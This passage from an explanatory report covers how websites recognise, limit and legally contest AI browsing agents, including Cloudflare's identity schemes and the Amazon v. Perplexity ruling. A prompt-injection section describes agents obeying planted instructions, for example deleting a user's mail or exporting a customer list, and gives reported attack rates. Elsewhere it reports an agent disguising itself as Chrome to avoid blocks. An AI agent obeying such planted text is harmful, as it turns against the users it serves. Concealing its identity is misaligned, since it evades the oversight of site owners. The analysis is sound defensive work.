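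Web Bot Auth makes an approved list easier to run and harder to cheat, but it gives site owners no new right to refuse visitors. Chen and colleagues found that few sites on Cloudflare currently turn away a bot merely because they don't know it, so what Noble describes is more a possibility than a current practice. But a large CDN could bring it about by changing one default. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from July, explores a compromise in which a bot could authenticate itself without the site learning which bot it is. This would make it harder for the site to single out a rival, but also harder to favour a bot with a good record.

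### Malicious, harmful and unwanted

People on both sides of these disputes call bots "bad" but mean different things by it. A bot is malicious if the person directing it intends to do wrong. It is harmful if it causes damage, regardless of intent. It is unwanted if the site owner would rather it stayed away.

| Case | Malicious | Harmful | Unwanted by the site owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card tester | Yes | Yes | Yes |
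| Faulty crawler that overloads a small site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kettle assistant at the most expensive shop | No | No | Yes |
| Ticket hoarder's bot, where the seller only cares about selling out | Arguably | Yes, to fans | No |

A site's owner can decide that a bot is unwanted without giving a reason, though the law may not enforce that decision, as Amazon has asked a court to do against Perplexity. Showing that a bot is harmful takes evidence, and the harm can fall on people the owner has no reason to protect, such as fans who find a concert sold out. Whether a bot is malicious depends on the intent of whoever is behind it, which the site usually can't see.

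It is hard to say whether lost advertising income counts as harm. A recipe site earns less when readers send AI assistants to it instead of visiting themselves, but it also earns less when they use an ad blocker or cook from a book. The answer depends on how far the site is entitled to readers' attention in return for the recipe, and site owners and users disagree about that.

Cloudflare's Agent setting records only what the site owner wants. An agent it blocks may be neither malicious nor harmful, and it may let the hoarder's bot through.

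## Whose intent counts when an agent acts for someone else?

A classic bot has one operator, and everything it does serves that operator's purpose. When a card-testing bot tries thousands of stolen numbers at a shop, the shop can assume the operator intended it. If an AI agent does the same, the intent may have come from the company that runs the agent, the person who gave it the task, or a stranger who left an instruction on a page the agent read.

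### Four sources of one act

An agent's actions on a site can reflect its operator, its end user, the model's own choice of steps and the text it reads. These influences are usually compatible. For example, a fan wants two seats at a concert, the company behind helper.example wants a satisfied customer, the model finds the right buttons, and the pages it reads are about the concert. When something goes wrong, only one of the four may be at fault.

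Sometimes the operator's intent is what counts. Suppose helper.example copies every price its agents see and sells the copies to the shops' competitors. The fan who asked for two seats knows nothing about this. Perplexity's dispute with Cloudflare would be a real example, if Cloudflare's account is right. People who used Perplexity's chatbot did not choose the names its bots used and had no way of noticing when those names changed.

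The end user can be at fault even when the operator runs an honest service. A thief might sign up to helper.example and ask its agent to buy a cheap phone case, then repeat the request with other stolen cards. Each order looks like ordinary shopping, but the thief learns which cards still work.

With prompt injection, the fault is in text that the agent reads. For example, someone writes a product review containing an instruction meant for AI agents, and an agent that came to compare prices obeys it. The operator, the user and the shop all mean well, and the shop may not know what the review contains. The model's own choices can also do damage when nobody intends harm.

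Even the operator may be more than one company. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* describes a person who types a question into one company's app, which is built on another company's AI assistant. The assistant's operator fetches the page, but the company behind the app decides to send the request. It is up to the courts to decide which of these parties legally "accesses" the site, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises that question.

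### Direct bots and intermediary agents

Cloudflare labels a bot "direct" if it serves its operator and "intermediary" if many other people can instruct it. The company made this distinction in August 2025, when it introduced its category of signed agents. It contrasted GPTBot, which does one repetitive job for OpenAI, with an agent that someone has told to book the best round trip to New York. The agent works for the traveller, even though it may run in a remote browser that belongs to a third company.

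The same software can qualify as a verified bot in one use and not in another. Cloudflare rents out cloud browsers, a service then called Browser Rendering, and also uses them for its own URL Scanner, which inspects web addresses. In 2025 URL Scanner qualified as a verified bot because Cloudflare directed all its traffic and gave it its own signature. Browser Rendering did not qualify because its customers decided where the browsers went. Since July 2026 intermediaries can be verified too. Cloudflare now lists the rented browsers, renamed Browser Run, as an intermediary, and says customers use them to take screenshots, make PDFs and let AI agents use the web.

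A site owner who admits Googlebot has to trust Google, while one who admits Browser Run has to trust both Cloudflare and whoever is renting the browser that day. Cloudflare calls this problem "transitive trust". Height comparisons are transitive because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cem, then Ann is taller than Cem. Trust does not carry over so reliably. In Lee and Becker's example, a site owner trusts the payment company Stripe, but not everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a weekend project.

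A valid signature can hide this gap because the site owner sees a reputable name, and that reputation belongs to the operator.

### Ten card testers among 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 people shop at one store through helper.example, and ten of them are testing stolen cards. All their requests carry the same signature, so if the store judges by signature alone, it must either block the service and turn away 9,990 honest customers or allow it and admit the ten thieves.

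Ten thieves among 10,000 users is 0.1%, which a store might tolerate if they made no more payment attempts than anyone else. But suppose each honest customer makes one payment a day and each thief tests 300 cards. Then 3,000 of the day's 12,990 payment attempts, or 23%, are card tests. The store's staff see only the total for helper.example, so they could easily conclude that almost a quarter of its users are criminals.

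| What the store does | Honest payments accepted, of 9,990 | Card tests let through, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the service | 9,990 | 3,000 |
| Blocks the service | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a random half of the service's attempts | About 4,995 | About 1,500 |
| Allows each user five attempts a day | 9,990 | 50 |

Limiting each user works far better than anything the store can do to the service as a whole. To do this, the store has to tell users apart, but it doesn't have to know who they are. A random number that stayed with each user for a day would be enough. How well the limit works also depends on how easily people can open accounts at helper.example, since thieves with 600 accounts could still make all 3,000 attempts by making five from each.

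Fingerprinting doesn't help much here, because users of a cloud service share its machines and addresses. When Cloudflare recognises an attack, its best response is often to block everything else from the same source. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that doing this to an agent platform could shut out people who only want to order a pizza.

The store could ask helper.example to deal with the ten customers, since the operator knows its own accounts and can see what tasks they set. This depends on the operator answering quickly and being willing to lose ten paying customers to protect its reputation. A large store can probably get that kind of attention, but a small one may only be able to block helper.example.

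### Showing the site which user is behind a request

One proposal is that intermediaries pass on information about the party they are working for. Web requests can already include a line called Forwarded, where an intermediary records details that would otherwise be lost. In Lee and Becker's example, the line contains the name "openai" and a statement that OpenAI will index and excerpt the page but not reproduce it in full. A site owner who allows OpenAI could then accept the request even if it came through several other companies.

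The example names a company, so it covers only part of the chain. It would help on Cloudflare's own developer platform, which many operators share. To single out ten card testers, the line would also have to distinguish between one operator's users. Cloudflare says it is experimenting with forwarding information about end users. The site would still have to trust the intermediary, which writes the line and could omit or invent a user.

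In November 2026, Cloudflare offered a different remedy, the hashed user ID. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) makes the case for it and deals with agents that run somewhere other than the user's device. According to Rijo, the post rests on an "Intermediation Principle", under which users and sites keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an agent stands between them. A site should therefore be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a person who sends an agent as if that person had come directly. Sites used to be able to block a go-between such as a VPN and ask people to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, but doesn't say when that will be.

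A hash function turns a piece of text, such as a username, into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the text. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* explains that Cloudflare makes the ID from the details people use to log in, and that each ID is unique to one site. The fan's account at tickets.example might become 7f3a, while the fan's bookshop account gets an unrelated ID. If account 7f3a starts buying forty tickets at a time, the seller can block it without blocking helper.example's other users.

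Cloudflare first announced these IDs as a defence against fraud by both people and bots, and offered them to its enterprise bot-management customers. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) introduces a dashboard, added in October 2026, for tracing abuse from one account to another. The November tool has the same name as these IDs, so it seems to be the same identifier, now applied to visits by agents.

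If so, the hashed ID identifies an account at the shop, not one at helper.example. A thief who checks out as a guest has no username to hash, and one who opens a new account for every card gets a new ID each time. To catch them, the shop would have to make everyone log in before paying and make new accounts hard to open. The hashed ID is more useful against abuse by established accounts, such as a reseller who uses one loyalty membership to buy through an agent all day.

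Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the wider problem to standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members.

### The privacy cost

Hashed IDs prevent shops from matching their customers by ID. Two retailers who compared their lists would find nothing in common, though they could still compare the email addresses customers had given them. A hashed ID hides little from the shop itself, which already knows its customers' usernames.

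An ID that an agent's operator assigned and sent to every site would reveal much more. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. Those with something to lose include people who use an agent because of a disability, people managing an illness, and people looking for new work without telling their current clients.

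Agents make this problem worse than ordinary web tracking does because they can disclose the whole task. A tracker might record that someone visited several airlines' websites. An agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan observes that nobody in the transaction needs all of that information. A ticket seller who asks agents to state their users' intent to try to catch hoarders would collect this kind of information from everyone else.

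Cloudflare has shared some of this concern. In its 2025 post, it rejected extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to their individual users, calling this "an unacceptable privacy risk". Lee and Becker concede that forwarded information may work only for "users who can afford to be identifiable".

### Limits without names

The store in the example only needs to count each user's attempts, and it might be able to do that without identifying anyone. Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, partly solves this problem. An AI platform could allow each logged-in user, say, 100 tokens an hour, and the user's agent would use one for each request. The tokens' issuer signs them without seeing their contents, so neither the issuer nor the site can tell which user a token came from. The site checks the signature and refuses any token it has seen before.

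Nobody can revoke these tokens once a user has them, and this weakness matters for card testing. A site that catches a thief on the third request can refuse that request, but the thief still has 97 tokens that look like everyone else's.

Cloudflare favours newer schemes called anonymous credentials. In one of these, Anonymous Credit Tokens, a user might start with a credential worth five payment attempts. For each attempt, the agent proves that the credential is genuine and has at least one attempt left, without revealing how many. The site then replaces it with a new credential worth one fewer. The site cannot link the new credential to the old one, but the user still runs out after five attempts. The site could also withhold the replacement after a suspicious payment, which would cut off one user among 10,000 without revealing which one.

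The platform still has to stop one person from collecting credentials under 600 accounts. Cloudflare expects the platform to do this to protect its reputation, since an issuer can stop trusting a platform that hands out too many credentials. The schemes are also unfinished. In the versions Cloudflare describes, both the issuer and the site need the issuer's private key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare unless developers adopt a less efficient variant.

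Cloudflare sums up the difficulty as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". The web has mostly been decentralized and anonymous, which is why a blocked visitor can come back under a new account. Logging in makes people accountable but takes away their anonymity. Keeping both accountability and anonymity probably requires someone to set and enforce rules for everyone, and whoever does so could become a gatekeeper. Cloudflare insists that the open web must stay decentralized and admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system.

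It also warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A site that now asks for proof of good conduct could later require proof that the visitor owns a recent phone or has a Google account. Anyone who couldn't provide that proof would lose access, even though the site never asked for their name.

### What should a site identify at all?

Flanagan suggests first asking why a site wants to identify an agent. It may want to settle who pays when something goes wrong, to serve agents more efficiently, to keep out attackers or to protect its business model. These aims need different information, and some may not require identifying the agent.

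A site could identify the software, the running copy of it, the authority somebody has given it, or the person who gave that authority. Distinguishing the copy from the software matters because an agent may start a second agent to do part of its job, and a site might want to stop one without stopping the other. Authority is closest to what a seller needs at the checkout, and a site can sometimes confirm it without knowing who the person is. For example, a token could show that its holder may spend up to $200 on two seats without identifying the person whose money it is.

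*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to check who runs an agent and whether its user has permitted the exact act before any consequential act. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) proposes that every request name both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. RFC 8693, a standard for access tokens, has had fields for both since 2020, though Darinor says most agent systems ignore them.

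Sites could reduce much of the disagreement by asking for different information from readers and buyers. Anyone can read a concert page in a browser without giving a name, so Cloudflare's principle gives the seller no reason to demand one from a reader who sends an agent. Someone who buys a ticket directly has to provide payment details, and often an account, and the seller can reasonably expect the same through an agent. Card testing happens at checkout, so identity checks to prevent it take less anonymity away from people. Limiting heavy reading is harder, because readers have never had to identify themselves and a few users of a shared agent can still overload a site.

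### Prompt injection

All these proposals assume that the user is responsible for what the agent does. Prompt injection breaks that assumption, because the agent may follow commands that someone else put in a web page. A language model receives its user's task and the page's contents as one body of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. Developers train models to ignore commands in web pages and add filters to detect them, but some still get through.

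When Anthropic began testing its browsing agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it reported that attacks in its trials succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack, a malicious email led the agent to delete the user's messages without asking first. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% in a different test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with better safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

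The rates come from attacks that Anthropic staged, and they predate the models in use in late 2026. They don't show how often agents encounter such text on ordinary sites. Even a low rate can make an attack worthwhile, because one planted review can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% follow its instructions, the attacker controls 100 of them.

A hijacked agent passes every identity check, because its signature, its user and its account are all real. In Darinor's hypothetical example, an agent with access to a company's customer database reads a web page and follows an instruction there to export the customer list. The company's log shows an employee running a permitted export at two in the morning. The log would be more accurate if it also named the agent, but it still would not show that the instruction came from a web page.

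If a site responds to a hijacking by blocking the hashed user ID, it blocks the victim, whether the agent runs in the cloud or in the user's own browser. The attacker never visited the site under any account and can wait for the next agent to read the review.

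## How does the law treat agents that hide or are unwelcome?

A site owner who cannot block an agent by technical means can ask a court to keep it out. Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws over its Comet browser, which shops on Amazon for users without disclosing that an AI agent is doing so. In August 2026, a federal appeals court had to decide who "accesses" a website when an agent does the browsing.

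### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Breaking it is a crime, and victims can also sue for damages. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company must prove in a suit like Amazon's:

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
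- It obtained information by doing so.
- The computer was a "protected" one.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user*, 2026), so almost every web server qualifies.

The CFAA requires a different intent from the one that makes site owners call a bot bad. A defendant must mean to enter the computer, but doesn't have to mean any harm there. Someone who breaks into a company's files out of curiosity can therefore be guilty. Someone with permission to read those files doesn't break this law by reading them for a bad reason, as the Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In that case, a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that a person exceeds authorised access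 only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases.

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, deal with visitors whom a website has told to stay away. One is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together, and it accessed Facebook with its users' permission. It continued after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that access after such a letter is unauthorised.

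In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court held that scraping pages open to the public is not access "without authorization". But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding the conduct.

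Amazon's position looked strong under these decisions. Comet's agent worked inside password-protected customer accounts, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Before Comet's release, Amazon warned Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. After the release, Amazon tried technical blocks, which failed. On 31 October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), telling it to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly. Perplexity could have identified them by adding a few words to Comet's User-Agent string, but Amazon would then have used those words to block Comet.

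Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a real person. Amazon wrote that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it involved "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying by a large company and said it endangered users' choice of assistant.

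On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have barred Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued. She thought the question close but found that Amazon would probably win. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if Amazon's customers had given theirs, which is the rule from *Power Ventures*.

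The order was due to take effect on 17 March but never did, because the Ninth Circuit paused it while Perplexity appealed, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. According to Stockopedia, they asked whether the agents or their users had "accessed" Amazon, and whether Perplexity had the unlawful intent that the CFAA requires. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one judge also worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a law much older than AI agents.

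### Why the court said the user was the visitor

On 4 August 2026 the judges unanimously set the injunction aside. Their reasoning depends on how Comet works, which they took largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a submission that Mozilla and three other organisations joined. Imagine a shopper who wants a kettle for under $40:

1. The shopper gives the task to Comet's agent, which the court calls the Assistant.
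2. Comet, running on the shopper's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
5. The Assistant clicks the link, and Comet requests the next page from Amazon.

Comet therefore communicates with Amazon only from the shopper's computer. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages but never contact Amazon.

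The court began with the word "access", which *Van Buren* had defined as entering a computer system or a part of one. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) divides the court's analysis of who had entered into two steps. First, Perplexity had not entered directly, because its machines never communicated with Amazon's. Second, Perplexity had not entered through the Assistant, because the user was the one who used it to enter.

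The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges took that word to mean people and legal entities such as companies. Judge Milan Smith wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Perplexity also argued that any intent to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon belonged to the user, who gave the instructions. The court did not need that argument, because a company that has not accessed a computer cannot have accessed it intentionally. The ruling is therefore about who accessed Amazon and settles little about whose intent counts when an agent makes its own choices.

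Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers are not passive, because they choose every step the Assistant takes. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions are not the same as gaining entry. In support of the court, someone who guides a shopper round a store by telephone has not entered the store. But that shopper does the walking, while Comet's user may be making dinner as the software completes the checkout. The less the user takes part, the harder it is to say that only the user is visiting.

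The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity). If Perplexity's access were illegal, its users might be criminals for helping it get in. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

Amazon had also sued under California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly and includes causing a computer to process data. But that law too applies to the person who gains access or causes it, and the court held that this was again the user.

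Amazon had clearly shown that Comet was unwanted, but the court also found its evidence of harm weak at this early stage. Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product and so make shopping on Amazon worse. The judges found this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. They considered the evidence of a security risk limited.

The ruling also did not depend on whether Comet disguised itself, though the disguise was the core of Amazon's complaint. Under the court's reading of the CFAA, an agent on the user's own computer therefore gains nothing by identifying itself.

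### What the ruling leaves open

The court declined to create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It limited its holding to the meaning of access in these two laws, to this Assistant and to the evidence so far. Since the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. Courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow the ruling.

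On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026) and called Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the trial court.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that server evidence contradicts. If that statement is about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation challenges the fact on which the whole August ruling rests. A different finding about that fact could revive the hacking claims.

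The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Unlike the CFAA, such terms can make disclosure matter, because a shop can require every agent to identify itself and treat failure to do so as a breach of contract.

Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms, but Perplexity, which made the browser they use, may not have. A contract normally binds only those who accept it, so Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms too, or else sue it for tortious interference, the separate wrong of causing other people to break their contracts. Amazon could also sue the customers or close their accounts, though few shops would want to penalize their own customers for making purchases.

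Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. Courts have applied it to computers, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court required some damage to the computer system or impairment of how it works. A badly written agent might meet that requirement by sending thousands of requests a minute, but opening a dozen pages to buy a kettle would fall far short.

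In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if every site can use its terms of service to turn its wishes into binding rules, people could face legal claims for not reading the terms of each site they visit. But he also asks why the law should not support a site that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon did. He writes that site owners need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more power than they need.

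### An agent in its operator's cloud

Perplexity won partly because Comet runs on the user's computer. Many other agents run on their operator's servers, and for them the first step of the court's reasoning gives the opposite answer. When a fan asks a cloud agent to buy concert tickets, the operator's machine contacts the ticket seller, receives the pages and submits the order, even if the fan's computer is switched off.

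That doesn't automatically make the operator the visitor. The court's other idea, that a person gains access with the help of a tool, might apply wherever the tool runs. Goldman compares the question to the Cablevision case, in which a cable company stored customers' television recordings on its own servers. A court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But that was a copyright case. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit assumed that a company whose own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook had accessed Facebook.

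Even if the operator is the visitor, Amazon or a ticket seller would still have to prove that it lacked authorisation. Combining the Ninth Circuit's decisions gives roughly the following position, though no court has yet applied them to a cloud agent:

| Where the agent runs | What it opens | Likely strength of a CFAA claim against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| User's computer | The user's account | Weak, because the user gains access (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) |
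| Operator's cloud | A page anyone may read | Weak, because a public page needs no authorisation (*hiQ*) |
| Operator's cloud | The user's account, before the site objects | Uncertain, because the user's permission may be enough |
| Operator's cloud | The user's account, after the site tells the operator to stop | Strongest, because the facts resemble *Power Ventures* |

Meta's cloud agent Muse comes close to the case in the last row. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who had used Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

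Amazon's reasons, according to Constantin, were that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and keep customers' login details. Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see people's passwords, which are kept in secure storage. Amazon also objected that agents skip its personalised shopping pages, which is more a commercial grievance than a security one. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

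*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no name that a robots.txt rule could include, and because the CFAA "was gone". The first reason is sound, since Meta started signing some of Muse's requests only about three weeks later. The second overstates the August ruling. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) more precisely describes Amazon as losing the use of hacking law against agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Amazon might still have a CFAA claim against a cloud agent that kept entering customers' accounts after a clear refusal.

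Some products fall between the two designs. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a case over Hannah Montana concert tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software that bought scarce tickets and sent their purchase requests through RMG's own IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster would have to sue the brokers instead under the new reasoning, or whether a company that helps this much legally becomes the visitor itself. The new ruling doesn't define how much help would make a company the visitor.

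An agent's autonomy also makes it harder to treat the user as the visitor. The court relied on the fact that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs directions from the user and from Perplexity's servers. A user who asks for a particular kettle and watches the purchase is easy to see as the visitor. But if the user says "keep the kitchen stocked" and the agent enters twenty shops over the next month, the user has not chosen the shops or the times. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability when an agent has more autonomy or its maker has more control over it. Those are separate matters, because an agent can have more autonomy without its maker deciding anything about a particular visit.

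After the ruling, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. An operator that follows this advice will move its agent onto the user's computer. The ruling thus gives operators a legal reason to choose the design that leaves site owners with the least information and makes agents hardest to recognise.

### Laws on ticket bots and undisclosed bots

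Other laws deal with automation directly. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, known as the BOTS Act, is a US federal law against evading limits on ticket purchases. A California law of 2018 forbids certain uses of bots that pass for people. The EU's AI Act requires AI systems to reveal themselves to the people they deal with. Each gives a different weight to the three criteria by which site owners judge bots:

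| Law | Intent | Disclosure | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Meaning to enter the computer; the purpose is irrelevant | No duty | Gaining access without authorisation |
| BOTS Act | No harmful purpose required | No duty | Getting round a ticket seller's controls |
| California's bot law | Meaning to mislead someone, for a commercial or electoral purpose | Protects the bot's user from liability | Communicating with someone online |
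| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | None required | Required, unless it is obvious | Dealing directly with people |

Of these laws, the BOTS Act comes closest to covering the ticket hoarder. It forbids circumventing a security measure that a seller uses to enforce a posted ticket limit or to keep its posted purchasing order fair. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also forbids people to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, or knew or should have known about it. The Act exempts software used to research security flaws or investigate violations.

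The Act's main prohibition does not mention bots, despite the law's name. If a concert limits buyers to four tickets, someone who opens ten accounts under false names to buy forty breaks the law even if they type every order by hand, while a program that openly buys four tickets for resale does not necessarily break it. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act, accusing three New York ticket brokers of using automated buying software, hundreds of fictitious accounts and hidden IP addresses. The settlements imposed $31 million in penalties, but the commission suspended most of that amount because the brokers could not pay.

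Lawmakers passed the Act in response to hoarding, but a court can apply it without establishing that anyone meant to hoard. This makes the Act easier to enforce, but it also catches some people with harmless purposes. For example, a fan might tell an agent to buy two seats, and the agent might solve a puzzle that the seller put at the head of its queue to keep software out. The fan wants only what any customer may have, yet the agent may have circumvented a control that protects the order in which customers buy tickets. It is an open question whether the fan, the operator or neither has broken the Act, much like the question about access in Amazon's case.

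California's law depends far more on intent. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A company that uses a bot posing as a customer to praise its products in a forum fits this description well. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

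The law fits Comet badly. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, but Comet acts through a customer's own account, which the customer also uses. Amazon could count as the person misled, since the law's definition of a person includes companies. But when Comet poses as Chrome to order a kettle, the content of the order is true, because the customer wants the kettle and will pay for it.

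Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of intent. Companies that provide an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. There are exceptions for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person and for some systems that the police use. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, including the marking of AI-generated content by existing systems, but did not propose changing this date. A provider that breaches the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

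The European disclosure duty is owed to human beings, so it gives a site owner little help in recognising agents. Article 50(1) does not require a browsing agent to reveal itself when it fills in a checkout form, because it is dealing with the shop's software. The duty may well apply if the agent asks about a late parcel in the shop's chat window and a human employee answers. However, the agent's provider could argue that it built the system to interact with its own users, not with other companies' staff.

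## Can an agent's purpose be read from its behaviour?

A law can require an agent to disclose that it is software, but the site owner still won't know what the agent is there to do. Several security firms now sell products that they say can identify an agent's purpose, using a method they call intent detection or intent-based classification. The products are aimed partly at agents that have already proved who they are. DataDome's *Intent-based Protection*, the documentation for one such product, argues that an agent can be legitimate and strongly authenticated while someone uses it for fraud.

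### What the products measure

DataDome's software inspects each request an agent makes. It collects much the same evidence as fingerprinting, but uses it to guess the agent's purpose. A fast check decides whether to block the request before it reaches the site. A slower analysis covers the whole session and everything the user has done, because some kinds of abuse only show over several steps.

The useful clues to an agent's purpose are which pages it opens and in what order, how fast it moves, what it targets and how often it repeats the same actions.

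DataDome gives the example of an agent whose signature stays valid throughout a session. The agent first looks at products at a human pace, fills a basket and checks prices. It then tries card numbers in different formats at the checkout, and finally probes the site for weaknesses. DataDome says its product would allow the shopping, flag the change at the checkout and block that session, without interrupting other people's sessions with the same agent.

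In *Agentic AI Is Here*, Klein (2025) uses a restaurant to explain Akamai's approach. An agent that books one table is welcome, but the same agent booking every table within seconds is not. Akamai looks for abnormal speed, repetition and patterns that don't fit what customers usually do. The Paypers' *Darwinium launches intent-based authentication for agentic commerce* describes a product from Darwinium, another fraud-prevention firm, that puts more obstacles in front of visitors it estimates to be riskier.

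All of these products infer purpose from behaviour. The web security firm cside writes that a burst of card submissions within a few minutes "is intent, not identity". Strictly, the burst is behaviour, and a wish to test stolen cards is the best explanation for it. A site owner can trust such an inference more when the behaviour has fewer other explanations.

The vendors also use the word "intent" to cover an agent's commercial effect on the customer. DataDome's intent layer is supposed to establish what agents are trying to do and whether that is good for the customer's business. In one of its examples, a loan comparison site's agent fills in applications for people, so they never visit the lender's own website and the lender loses its chance to sell them anything else. DataDome accepts that this is not fraud and says the lender has to make a strategic decision. Detecting that an honest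 agent may be unwanted is useful, but it has little to do with anyone's intent.

### Card testing and stolen passwords

Intent detection works best on abuse that cannot succeed without leaving a pattern. For example, a thief with 3,000 stolen cards has to submit them somewhere to find out which still work. An honest shopper whose card fails may try one or two others, but very few people have twenty cards to try.

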